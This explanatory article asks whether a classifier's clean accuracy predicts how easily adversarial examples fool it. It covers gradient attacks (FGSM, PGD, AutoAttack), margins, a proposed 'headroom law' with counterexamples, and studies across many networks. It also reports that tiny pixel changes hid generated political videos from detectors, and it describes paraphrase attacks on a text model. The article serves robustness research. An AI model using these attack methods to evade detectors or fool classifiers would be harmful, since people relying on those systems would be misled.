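# Does clean accuracy predict how easily a model can be attacked?

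## What do clean accuracy, headroom, margin and reachability measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "real" or "generated" for a video clip. Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as altering an input to a working model so that the model's answer changes. The alteration is often so slight that people would still put the input in its original class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated such examples against spam filters in 2004 and deep neural networks in 2013.

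Measuring clean accuracy takes one run of the model per test input. Measuring robustness, the ability to withstand attack, means searching around every input for a change that makes the model answer wrongly. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) describes a thorough search as computationally prohibitive for large models or large test sets. If clean accuracy predicted how many correct answers an attacker can overturn, developers could skip much of that search. They would also have reason to expect a more accurate model to be safer.

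### A small change and its budget

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They shifted every value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, and GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into classes, labelled the altered copy a gibbon. The shift is about one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary digital image, the smallest change the file can store. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the photograph.

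Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size (an invented figure), a shift of 0.007 per value raises the score by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

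*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated political video and found that changes of one gray level per pixel hid nearly every generated clip from the detectors not built to resist attacks.

Any statement about robustness needs a budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images there are three common ways to measure a change:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
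- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root.
- ℓ0 is the number of values changed, whatever the size of each change.

The size of a change depends heavily on which distance is used. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 color image by 8 gray levels gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 8, an ℓ2 distance of about 443 and the maximum ℓ0 distance, 3,072. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives the maximum ℓ∞ distance, 255, an ℓ2 distance of 255 and an ℓ0 distance of only 1.

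The unit of an attack budget depends on the kind of data. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (Kumar and Mishra, 2026) studied models that handle many kinds of graph (networks of nodes joined by edges). One attack could add or remove up to 5, 10 or 20% of a graph's edges. Another could make at most eight word edits to a class description, and had to keep its meaning close to the original. Edges can't be converted into words or gray levels, so two budgets can be equal only if they are for the same kind of attack.

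Kumar and Mishra also distinguish realizable attacks, which produce an input that the model would accept, from unrealizable ones. A tester with access to a model's internals can alter the numbers that the model uses to represent an input. This may reveal a weakness that no outsider could exploit, because no actual graph or text produces the altered numbers.

### Four numbers for one model

A hypothetical model sorts images into ten classes and is tested on 1,000 images, 100 from each class. It classifies 900 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 0.90. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 gray levels then makes the model misclassify 360 of those 900, which leaves 540 correct.

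Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Here it is 540/1,000, or 0.54. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker does not change images that the model already gets wrong.

Attack success is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy = (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.90 = 0.40.

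Dividing by clean accuracy separates the errors the attack causes from those the model already makes. A weaker model with a clean accuracy of 0.60 and a robust accuracy of 0.54 would have the same robust accuracy as the first model, but an attack success of only 0.10.

Headroom, a term from Kumar and Mishra, is clean accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right one time in ten, so the invented model has a headroom of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Subtracting the guessing accuracy makes comparisons between tasks with different numbers of classes fairer. For example, a clean accuracy of 0.60 means a headroom of 0.50 with ten classes but only 0.10 with two.

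Reachability is the share of correctly classified inputs that some allowed change would flip, whether or not anyone has found that change. Unlike attack success, it does not depend on the attacker's skill. Because the attack flipped 360 images, the invented model's reachability at 8 gray levels is at least 0.40. A better attack might show that it is higher.

### How testers attack, and how developers defend

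Most attacks on images use the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel at once by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead. After each step, it moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit and recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it relies on gradients alone.

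They also used it for defense. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training inputs and then adjusts the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Formally, the inner step maximizes the loss over changes to the input, and the outer step adjusts the model to minimize this worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against changes of up to 8 gray levels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, whereas ordinary training could reach 95.2%. The same network's robust accuracy at 8 gray levels was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. NIST counts adversarial training among three classes of defense that have held up, and notes that it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

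Even PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) traced this to two causes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. First, PGD uses a fixed step size, which may suit one model and not another. Second, when a model's scores are very large, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow even where adversarial examples exist. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now a standard test suite. It combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from published papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original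 paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

### Input margins and logit margins

The input margin is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the model's decision. Geometrically, it is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The margin gives more detail than an attack at one budget, which only separates inputs that flip from those that do not. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets the margin of a misclassified input to zero, since the attacker doesn't need to change it.

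For a linear model with two classes, this distance under ℓ∞ is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A deep network has no such formula. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear only as long as none of them switches. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 on-off patterns, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie in the region for any of them. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving facts about such networks, verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

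Researchers estimate the margin by attacking the model. If an attack succeeds with a change of 5 gray levels, the margin is at most 5. If it fails, the margin may be larger, or the attack may have missed a change within that limit that would have worked, so when these estimates are wrong, they are too high.

The logit margin takes very little computation by comparison, because measuring it requires only one ordinary run of the model. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the top two scores are 7.1 for "cat" and 5.6 for "dog", the margin is 1.5.

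The logit margin depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the scores by ten lowers it to 0.15 but, as Croce and Hein point out, changes no decision. Every input margin also stays the same. Converting a gap in scores into a distance in gray levels requires knowing how far a change to the input can move the scores. The gain, κ, is how far one unit of budget can move the score toward the boundary. Cakiroglu and colleagues use "reach" for the farthest an attack can move the score within its whole budget. An input keeps its label when its score is farther from the boundary than the attack's reach.

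### What clean accuracy leaves out

If misclassified inputs are assigned a margin of zero, an input is correctly classified exactly when its margin is positive. Clean accuracy is therefore the share of inputs with positive margins, regardless of their size. Kumar and Mishra express this using the margin distribution F(m), the share of test inputs whose margin is at most m. Clean accuracy is then 1 − F(0). If the margins are input margins, robust accuracy against a perfect attacker with budget B is 1 − F(B), another point on the curve 1 − F(m).

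Three models can each have a clean accuracy of 0.90 and a headroom of 0.80 but very different robust accuracy. If 360 of the invented model's 900 correct images have input margins of at most 8 gray levels, its robust accuracy at that budget is 0.54 against a perfect attacker. A second model classifies the same 900 images correctly, but only 45 of them have margins that small, so its robust accuracy is 0.855. In a third model, all 900 margins are below one gray level, so its robust accuracy is 0.

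Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely margins track robust accuracy on real networks, most of them adversarially trained. They estimated the input margin of every test image with FAB and calculated the share of images that were correctly classified with margins above 8 gray levels. That share differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for models of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Good estimates of the input margins therefore give robust accuracy almost directly. Clean accuracy includes correctly classified images with any margin, so it can predict robust accuracy only if the share with large margins happens to rise and fall with it.

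### Comparing two rankings

Clean accuracy might be useful as an inexact predictor if models with higher clean accuracy were generally harder to attack. Rank correlation measures how well the ranking of models by clean accuracy agrees with their ranking by difficulty of attack, on a scale from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (the same order).

Rank correlation has two common versions. Spearman's replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D by clean accuracy and A, C, B, D by robust accuracy. The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, B and C, so Kendall's coefficient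 is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's is 0.80. With only four models, neither coefficient is strong evidence of a relationship, because one random ordering in 24 would agree perfectly.

The sign of the correlation depends on which outcome is compared with clean accuracy. If more accurate models are harder to attack, clean accuracy correlates positively with robust accuracy and negatively with attack success and reachability.

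The question is whether ranking a set of models by clean accuracy, or by margin, also ranks them by reachability when the kind of attack and the budget are fixed. The same question applies to one model on a set of tasks.

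## When does higher clean accuracy imply fewer successful attacks?

Kumar and Mishra proposed an answer in the supplement to their study of graph models. Their "headroom law" starts with the budget an attacker needs to change the model's prediction on one input and builds up to a comparison of whole tasks. The argument doesn't depend on graphs, so it can be checked for any classifier that meets its assumptions.

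### The budget that flips one input

The law treats a model as two steps. An encoder turns the input into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder picks the class according to which side of a boundary the representation lies on. The margin m is the distance from the representation to that boundary. The gain κ is how far one unit of budget can push the representation straight toward it. With a margin of 1.5 and a gain of 0.5, the attacker needs a budget of 3. In general, the input flips at a budget of

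b = m/κ.

This flip budget is an estimate of the input margin, since both measure the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. The formula rests on three assumptions:

- Near the representation, the boundary is flat, so one number gives the distance to it.
- The encoder is smooth: a small enough change to the input moves the representation in proportion to the change.
- The budget is so small that neither the direction of the boundary nor this proportion changes along the way.

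To derive the gain κ, let n be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the representation toward the boundary. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how fast each number in the representation changes with each input value. A change δ to the input moves the representation by Jδ, and the part of that movement toward the boundary is n·Jδ. This equals (Jᵀn)·δ, where Jᵀn lists how much each input value contributes to the movement. If δ has length at most B, the product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Jᵀn, where it equals B times the length of Jᵀn. The gain κ is therefore the length of Jᵀn, and the prediction flips once κB reaches m.

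"Length" here means ℓ2 distance, and the attacker's gain depends on which distance the budget limits. Suppose a model reads two pixels. Raising the first by one gray level moves the score 0.3 toward the boundary, and raising the second by the same amount moves it 0.4 away. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second, for a gain of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 per gray level. Under an ℓ2 budget the gain is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. An input with a margin of 1.4 therefore flips at 2 gray levels in ℓ∞ and at 2.8 in ℓ2. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule that a small attack changes a model's loss by the budget times the "dual norm" of the gradient, which is the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ and the ordinary length for ℓ2. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness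 of classifiers from a global perspective* that the corresponding formula for the margin of a linear classifier is exact at any budget.

Other researchers have arrived at the same ratio. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, divided the gap between two logits by the rate at which an attack closes it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, derived it for paraphrases that change a text classifier's answer. Cakiroglu and colleagues call margin divided by reach a break budget, and found that in their video detectors, reach grew roughly in proportion to the budget.

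### Where the formula breaks down

Real encoders are curved, so the formula becomes less accurate as the budget grows. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, for small budgets, the error in the predicted movement grows at most with the square of the budget. Doubling the budget doubles the predicted movement but can quadruple the error.

They tested the approximation on FinBERT, a model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Their budget was the distance between the original sentence and the altered one, as measured by a second language model. Words have no derivatives, so they let each position in the sentence hold an adjustable mixture of words. The predicted and actual shifts in the score agreed up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the actual shift was smaller than predicted, because a mixture cannot move farther than the words it contains.

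*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the error of the straight-line approximation for changes of 8 gray levels to 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The error depended strongly on how many values the change altered, even though each altered value moved by the same amount. It was also much higher for changes an attacker would choose, made with the fast gradient sign method, than for random ones.

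Some defenses make the gain at an input a less reliable guide to its robustness. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), training a model to have small gradients at its training points can produce sharp curvature right beside them. A tester who measures a margin of 1 and a gain of 0.01 per gray level at such a point might predict that the input can withstand a change of 100 gray levels, when the score could collapse after two.

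Discrete edits violate the smoothness assumption. An attacker cannot add 0.4 of an edge to a graph, so a flip budget of 2.4 edits means at least three. The assumption fails more seriously for GFT, one of the models that Kumar and Mishra attacked, because GFT replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A tiny push usually leaves the entry unchanged, so the gain is zero and the predicted flip budget is infinite, but a larger push switches the entry and can change the answer.

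With text, the attacker must also find a suitable sentence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari generated paraphrases of 185 financial sentences, typically about 35 for each. At the largest budgets, the formula predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped, but a search through all the paraphrases flipped only 39%. The shortfall came partly from the approximation and partly from the search, which had few candidates in the directions that matter. The formula was better at ranking sentences by the budget needed to flip them. Across 184 sentences, the predicted budget had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the smallest budget that worked, though the prediction was too low every time.

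Finally, the formula applies to each input separately. In a graph, one edit can affect many nodes, and all the model's predictions come from the same edited graph. Suppose 100 nodes can each be flipped by a single edit, but a different one for each node. With a budget of one edit, counting node by node gives a reachability of 100%, although any one edit flips only one node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses the fact that all predictions share one graph to prove much stronger guarantees than methods that let the attacker use a different graph against each prediction. Kumar and Mishra acknowledge that their law ignores this coupling between predictions and treats edge edits as continuous.

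### From one input to a whole task

Where the formula does hold, the share of inputs that an attacker can flip with budget B is

R(B) = Pr[m ≤ κB].

If the probability covers only correctly classified inputs, R(B) is reachability. If it covers all test inputs, with misclassified ones given margins of zero or below, R(B) is the share that the model gets wrong under attack, or 1 minus robust accuracy. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that misclassified inputs need this treatment because flipping a wrong answer in a two-class task makes it right, so the flip should not count as a successful attack.

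Kumar and Mishra compare two tasks using first-order stochastic dominance. Task X dominates task Y if, for every threshold, the share of inputs with margins at or below it is no larger in X than in Y. X can have a higher average margin than Y without dominating it. If each task has 1,000 test inputs, sorted from smallest margin to largest, X dominates Y when every margin in X is at least as large as the margin at the same position in Y.

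The proof is short. Let F be each task's margin distribution, and let the gain be the same number κ for every input in both tasks. Then R(B) = F(κB). Dominance says that F for X is never above F for Y, at κB or anywhere else, so

R_X(B) = F_X(κB) ≤ F_Y(κB) = R_Y(B)

at every budget. Setting B to zero shows that X also has at least as high a clean accuracy. The implication does not run the other way, because clean accuracy gives the value of F only at zero.

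Lower attack success is guaranteed only if the margins of the correctly classified inputs are larger throughout their distribution. Larger margins over all test inputs are not enough. Suppose the gain is 1 and task X has a clean accuracy of 0.90, with a margin of 2 on half of all its test inputs and 0.5 on another 40%. Task Y has a clean accuracy of only 0.45, and all its correctly classified inputs have a margin of 2. Over all test inputs, X dominates Y. At a budget of 1, X also has the higher robust accuracy, 0.50 against 0.45. But the attack succeeds on 44% of X's correctly classified inputs and on none of Y's. Many of the additional inputs that are correctly classified in X are close to the boundary, so they raise both its clean accuracy and its attack success.

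### Equal accuracy, different spread

Tasks C and D both have a clean accuracy of 90% and a gain of 1. In C, every correctly classified input has a margin of 1. In D, half of the correctly classified inputs have a margin of 0.2 and half have a margin of 1.8, so the average is also 1. The table gives the robust accuracy for both tasks and for a version of C with a gain of 3.

| Budget | Task C | Task D | Task C with gain 3 |
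|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.5, C loses none of its correct answers and D loses half. At 1.2 the order reverses, because C has lost all of its correct answers and D still has its large-margin inputs. Neither task dominates, since 10% of C's inputs and 55% of D's have margins of at most 0.5, while 100% of C's and 55% of D's have margins of at most 1.2. Two different distributions with the same average must cross like this, because if one dominated the other, it would have the higher average.

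Slightly higher clean accuracy doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy either. If D's clean accuracy rose to 96%, with the same half-and-half split, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would be 48%, still far below C's 90%.

Risse and colleagues gave a similar example of two classifiers with perfect clean accuracy. At one attack budget, the first is wrong on half the inputs and the second on none. At twice that budget, the first is still wrong on half, but the second is wrong on all. They also proved that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are two perfectly accurate classifiers, one more robust at every budget on the first list and the other more robust at every budget on the second.

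Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show that the curves of real networks cross too. At 1 gray level, an adversarially trained network misclassified 38% of attacked images, and a network trained with a different robust loss misclassified 43%. At 4 gray levels the error rates were 68% and 57%, and at 8 they were 92% and 73%. Of four defended networks, the adversarially trained one was the most robust at 1 gray level and the least robust at 8.

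At very small perturbation budgets, only the inputs closest to the decision boundary can be attacked successfully. Cubuk and colleagues found that, across many networks and datasets, the accuracy lost to gradient attacks such as PGD grew roughly in proportion to the budget, following a power law with exponents between 0.9 and 1.3. They attributed this to the many inputs whose top two logits are almost equal.

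### What must two tasks share?

Raising C's gain from 1 to 3 lowers its flip budget from 1 to 0.33, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 drops from 90% to zero, even though its clean accuracy and margins stay the same. Kumar and Mishra guard against this by requiring that the two tasks "share the gain law". Their proof treats the gain as a single number, but in a real model it varies from input to input. Under some natural readings of "share the gain law", the result is false.

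One reading is that the same formula links gain to margin in both tasks. Suppose that formula is κ = m². The flip budget m/κ is then 1/m, so an input with a margin of 2 flips at a budget of 0.5, while an input with a margin of 0.5 flips only at a budget of 2. An attacker with budget B can flip every correctly classified input whose margin is at least 1/B, and a task with larger margins throughout has at least as many of those inputs. The dominance result is therefore reversed at every budget. If κ = m, every input flips at a budget of 1, whatever its margin. Under a shared formula, the dominance result holds only if m/κ never falls as m rises, as with κ = √m.

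Another reading is that both tasks have the same mix of gains. This works if gain is independent of margin. For any particular gain k, dominance ensures that F_X(kB) ≤ F_Y(kB), and averaging over the same mix of gains preserves the inequality. Without independence it can fail. In the following example, half the inputs in each task have a gain of 1 and half a gain of 4:

- In task X, the inputs with margin 2 have gain 4, and those with margin 4 have gain 1. They flip at budgets of 0.5 and 4.
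- In task Y, the inputs with margin 1.5 have gain 1, and those with margin 3.6 have gain 4. They flip at budgets of 1.5 and 0.9.

X has larger margins than Y throughout and the same mix of gains, but attacks with a budget of 0.7 succeed on half of X's inputs and none of Y's.

Comparing the flip budgets themselves always works. R(B) is the share of inputs with b ≤ B, so one task is no more reachable than another at every budget exactly when its flip budgets stochastically dominate the other's. Comparing margins instead is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how much the gain varies across inputs. Cubuk and colleagues made this approximation by replacing each input's gain with the dataset average. Their estimates still correlated strongly with the actual flip budgets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

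### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive constant changes its logit margins but not its decisions or flip budgets. Suppose the top two logits differ by 1.5 and an attack can close the gap by 0.25 per gray level. The input flips at 1.5/0.25 = 6 gray levels. If a developer multiplies every logit by ten, the gap becomes 15 and the attack closes it by 2.5 per gray level, so the input still flips at 6. In general, a constant c multiplies both the margin m and the gain per gray level κ, so the flip budget stays at cm/(cκ) = m/κ.

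The rescaled model therefore has logit margins ten times as large on every input. These margins dominate those of the original model, but the two models are equally easy to attack. The dominance result doesn't apply because the two models' gains also differ by a factor of ten. To remove this ambiguity, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rescale the final layer's weights to length 1 before measuring the margin. Kumar and Mishra likewise prefer a unitless ratio for comparing models, because the gains they fit change with the units of the budget.

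Only multiplying the score by a constant leaves the formula's result unchanged. Suppose a developer cubes the score of a two-class model that decides by the score's sign. The decisions and the distance to the boundary stay the same. But the margin becomes m³ and the gain, by the chain rule, becomes 3m²κ, so the formula now gives m/(3κ), a third of its previous result. The result changes because the formula assumes a constant gain, while the cubed score flattens out toward the boundary.

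### When clean accuracy is enough

Clean accuracy could rank tasks correctly by robust accuracy if their margin distributions all had the same shape and spread. Suppose margins, counted as negative for misclassified inputs, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the gain is 1. The average margin is then 1.28 for a task with 90% clean accuracy and 1.64 for one with 95%. At a budget of 1, robust accuracy is 61% for the first task and 74% for the second. But if the second task's standard deviation is 0.5 and its clean accuracy is still 95%, its average margin is only 0.82, and its robust accuracy falls to 36%.

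Kumar and Mishra accept that their law holds for clean accuracy only when clean accuracy tracks the whole margin distribution, and they dropped the clean-accuracy version after it failed on realizable attacks. A developer can't confirm this condition from clean accuracy, because checking it means measuring the margins. Together, the following conditions are enough for clean accuracy to give the right order at every budget for which the formula holds:

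- The attacker makes the same kind of change in both tasks, with budgets in the same unit, and finds the best change available.
- The budget is small enough for the straight-line approximation, the edits can be treated as continuous, and the attacker can choose a separate change for each input.
- The task with the higher clean accuracy has the larger margins throughout the distribution, so the two margin distributions never cross.
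- The gain is the same constant in both tasks, or it varies independently of the margin and has the same distribution in both. A constant gain that is lower in the more accurate task also works.
- If the outcome is attack success or reachability rather than robust accuracy, the more accurate task also has the larger margins throughout when only correctly classified inputs count.

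## Among models trained for one task, are the more accurate ones harder to attack?

Clean accuracy might still be useful for ranking real models by robustness, even though few come with a guarantee that their margin distributions never cross. Researchers have tested this by attacking many models built for the same task. Among adversarially trained models, the more accurate ones are usually more robust. The relationship is weak among ordinarily trained models, which learned only from unaltered inputs, and its direction varies between studies.

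### Ordinary models on ImageNet

The early evidence suggested that accurate models were easier to attack. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers from 2012 to 2017 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the model give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random. The attacks almost always succeeded, so the useful comparison was the size of the change. For six of the models, the average ℓ∞ change D depended on the clean error rate E roughly as

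D = 0.062 + 0.029 ln E,

with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, a 2012 network with an error rate of 43.1%, the formula gives 9.6 gray levels. For NASNet, the most accurate of the 18, it gives 2.8. Halving the error rate costs about five gray levels.

This kind of test uses only the images that a model classifies correctly, so more accurate models are tested on harder images. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and found the same trend.

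The choice of the six models is a bigger problem. They form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tested model beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two models on a frontier, the more accurate must be the less robust, since otherwise it would beat the other on both. A line fitted to a frontier therefore slopes downward even if accuracy and robustness are unrelated across the full set. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network left out of the fit, was less accurate than 15 of the other models and still among the easiest to fool.

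Architecture affected robustness more than network size did. Networks of the same family were fooled by input changes of similar magnitude, whatever their depth, though in three families the deeper networks withstood slightly larger ℓ∞ changes. In one of these, the ResNets, the deeper networks were also more accurate, so accuracy and robustness rose together, contrary to the trend along the frontier.

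Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, found the opposite trend in a much larger and newer collection of 283 networks: the more accurate ones tended to be harder to attack. For each network, they attacked one ImageNet photograph from each of the 1,000 classes and recorded the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled it. The average size of this change had a Spearman correlation of +0.70 with clean accuracy, or +0.72 when they used ℓ∞ instead. Su and colleagues' formula also can't apply to their most accurate network, which scored 89.6%, because the formula reaches zero at 88.2%, where an attacker could fool the network without changing the image.

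Linsley and colleagues used a weak attack, though, with three steps of PGD. An attack that stops early tends to miss smaller changes that would have worked. If it misses more of them on newer networks, those networks will look more robust than they are. Some of the correlation could also come from newer designs replacing older ones. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, withstood larger changes than convolutional networks, the older design that slides small filters across the image.

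A stronger attack gave a less encouraging result. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 models from Brain-Score, a library that scores vision models on a set of engineering tasks and on their resemblance to brain activity and human behavior. They used small budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gray level because the usual ones push many models' robust accuracy to zero, making those models impossible to rank. The average engineering score explained at most 27% of the variance in robust accuracy, a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude. At 1 gray level, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

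That score is only a rough stand-in for clean accuracy because it averages many benchmarks, including ones with distorted or unusual images. The correlations between individual engineering benchmarks and robust accuracy ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Tests of whether a model recognizes objects by shape or by texture had some of the strongest positive correlations.

### The same training for 6,466 architectures

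Published models differ in training data, training time and architecture all at once. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) removed most of these differences by attacking every network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers that all had the same ordinary training. Each network repeats a building block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

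The most accurate architectures were far from the most robust. Jung and colleagues searched for the architecture with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks they found averaged 94.7% clean accuracy but 18.7% robust accuracy at 1 gray level under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy in the catalogue under the same attack was 54.0%.

Size doesn't explain the differences in robustness. Among 408 architectures with the same number of parameters, average accuracy across the attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. Replacing one filter operation in the most accurate architecture with simple averaging made the network smaller and more robust but lowered its clean accuracy.

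Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Robust NAS under adversarial training*) then adversarially trained the same 6,466 architectures against changes of up to 8 gray levels. The table shows the Spearman correlation on CIFAR-10 between clean accuracy and robust accuracy under changes of that size, first for Jung and colleagues' ordinary networks and then for the adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
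|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| PGD (many steps) | 0.322 | 0.985 |

Among models with ordinary training, clean accuracy appears to predict robustness very well under the one-step attack, but most of the correlation disappears under the stronger attack. Some of that drop may come from the size of the allowed perturbation, since a many-step attack at 8 gray levels can leave ordinary networks with so few correct answers that their ranking reflects tiny differences. But the gap between 18.7% and 54.0% at 1 gray level is much too large for that explanation.

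A developer using adversarial training could choose an architecture by clean accuracy and lose almost no robust accuracy. The best search for clean accuracy found networks with an average robust accuracy of 47.8% under PGD at 8 gray levels. Searching directly for robust accuracy under that attack gave 48.1%, and the most robust architecture had 48.2%.

In Wu and colleagues' figures, an architecture's PGD accuracy after adversarial training had a correlation of 0.970 with its clean accuracy after ordinary training, but only 0.382 with its PGD accuracy after ordinary training. This is likely because clean accuracy measures how well an architecture learns from the images it is trained on. Architectures that learn well would therefore become robust when trained on attacked images. Ordinary training doesn't include attacked images, so any robustness it produces would be a side effect that varies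 for other reasons.

Clean and robust accuracy can be very highly correlated across a whole catalogue of models even if they rank the best models differently. Wu and colleagues found that the two rankings agreed well for the poorer architectures and less well near the top. Cubuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in 9,360 networks from an architecture search, each trained for only ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Robust accuracy under FGSM rose strongly with clean accuracy overall, but it varied by 22 percentage points among the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy. Developers usually choose from the most accurate models, where clean accuracy is least useful for predicting robustness.

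### Published adversarially trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues studied adversarially trained networks, mostly from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended models with AutoAttack. Unlike the networks in the architecture catalogue, these differ in training method and data as well as design, but those with higher clean accuracy still tend to be more robust. For the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, the Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8 gray levels is 0.88, calculated from the published figures.

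Clean accuracy has a correlation of −0.71 with attack success, so the more accurate networks also tend to lose a smaller share of their correct answers. For the 13 CIFAR-100 networks, clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with robust accuracy and −0.46 with attack success. With so few networks, the −0.46 could plausibly be due to chance.

Some networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differ greatly in robustness. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, a small standard architecture, trained with different methods. One has 80.4% clean and 40.2% robust accuracy, and the other has 80.2% and 51.1%. The attack overturns half of the first network's correct answers and 36% of the second's. In another pair, the network that Ding and colleagues trained to enlarge its input margins has 84.4% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy, while a ResNet-18 from 2021 has 84.6% and 55.5%.

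The overall correlation also owes a lot to differences that raise both kinds of accuracy at once:

- **Model size.** The eight ResNet-18s average 81.8% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy. The six networks with the larger WideResNet-28-10 architecture average 90.2% and 62.6%.
- **Year.** Among those six WideResNets, the one from 2019 has 87.1% clean and 54.9% robust accuracy. Two from 2023 have about 92% and 67%.
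- **Extra data.** Some developers add photographs from outside the standard training set, or images made by a generative model. On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, about a quarter of the models used additional data.

These differences overlap, and 19 networks are too few to separate them. But Ngnawé and colleagues trained five of the ResNet-18s themselves, using the same setup with a different adversarial training method for each. Among these five, the positive correlation disappears. The most accurate, at 81.9%, is the least robust, at 36.9%, and the Spearman correlation is −0.3. Five networks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result suggests that much of the positive correlation among the 19 comes from better architectures, data and general technique.

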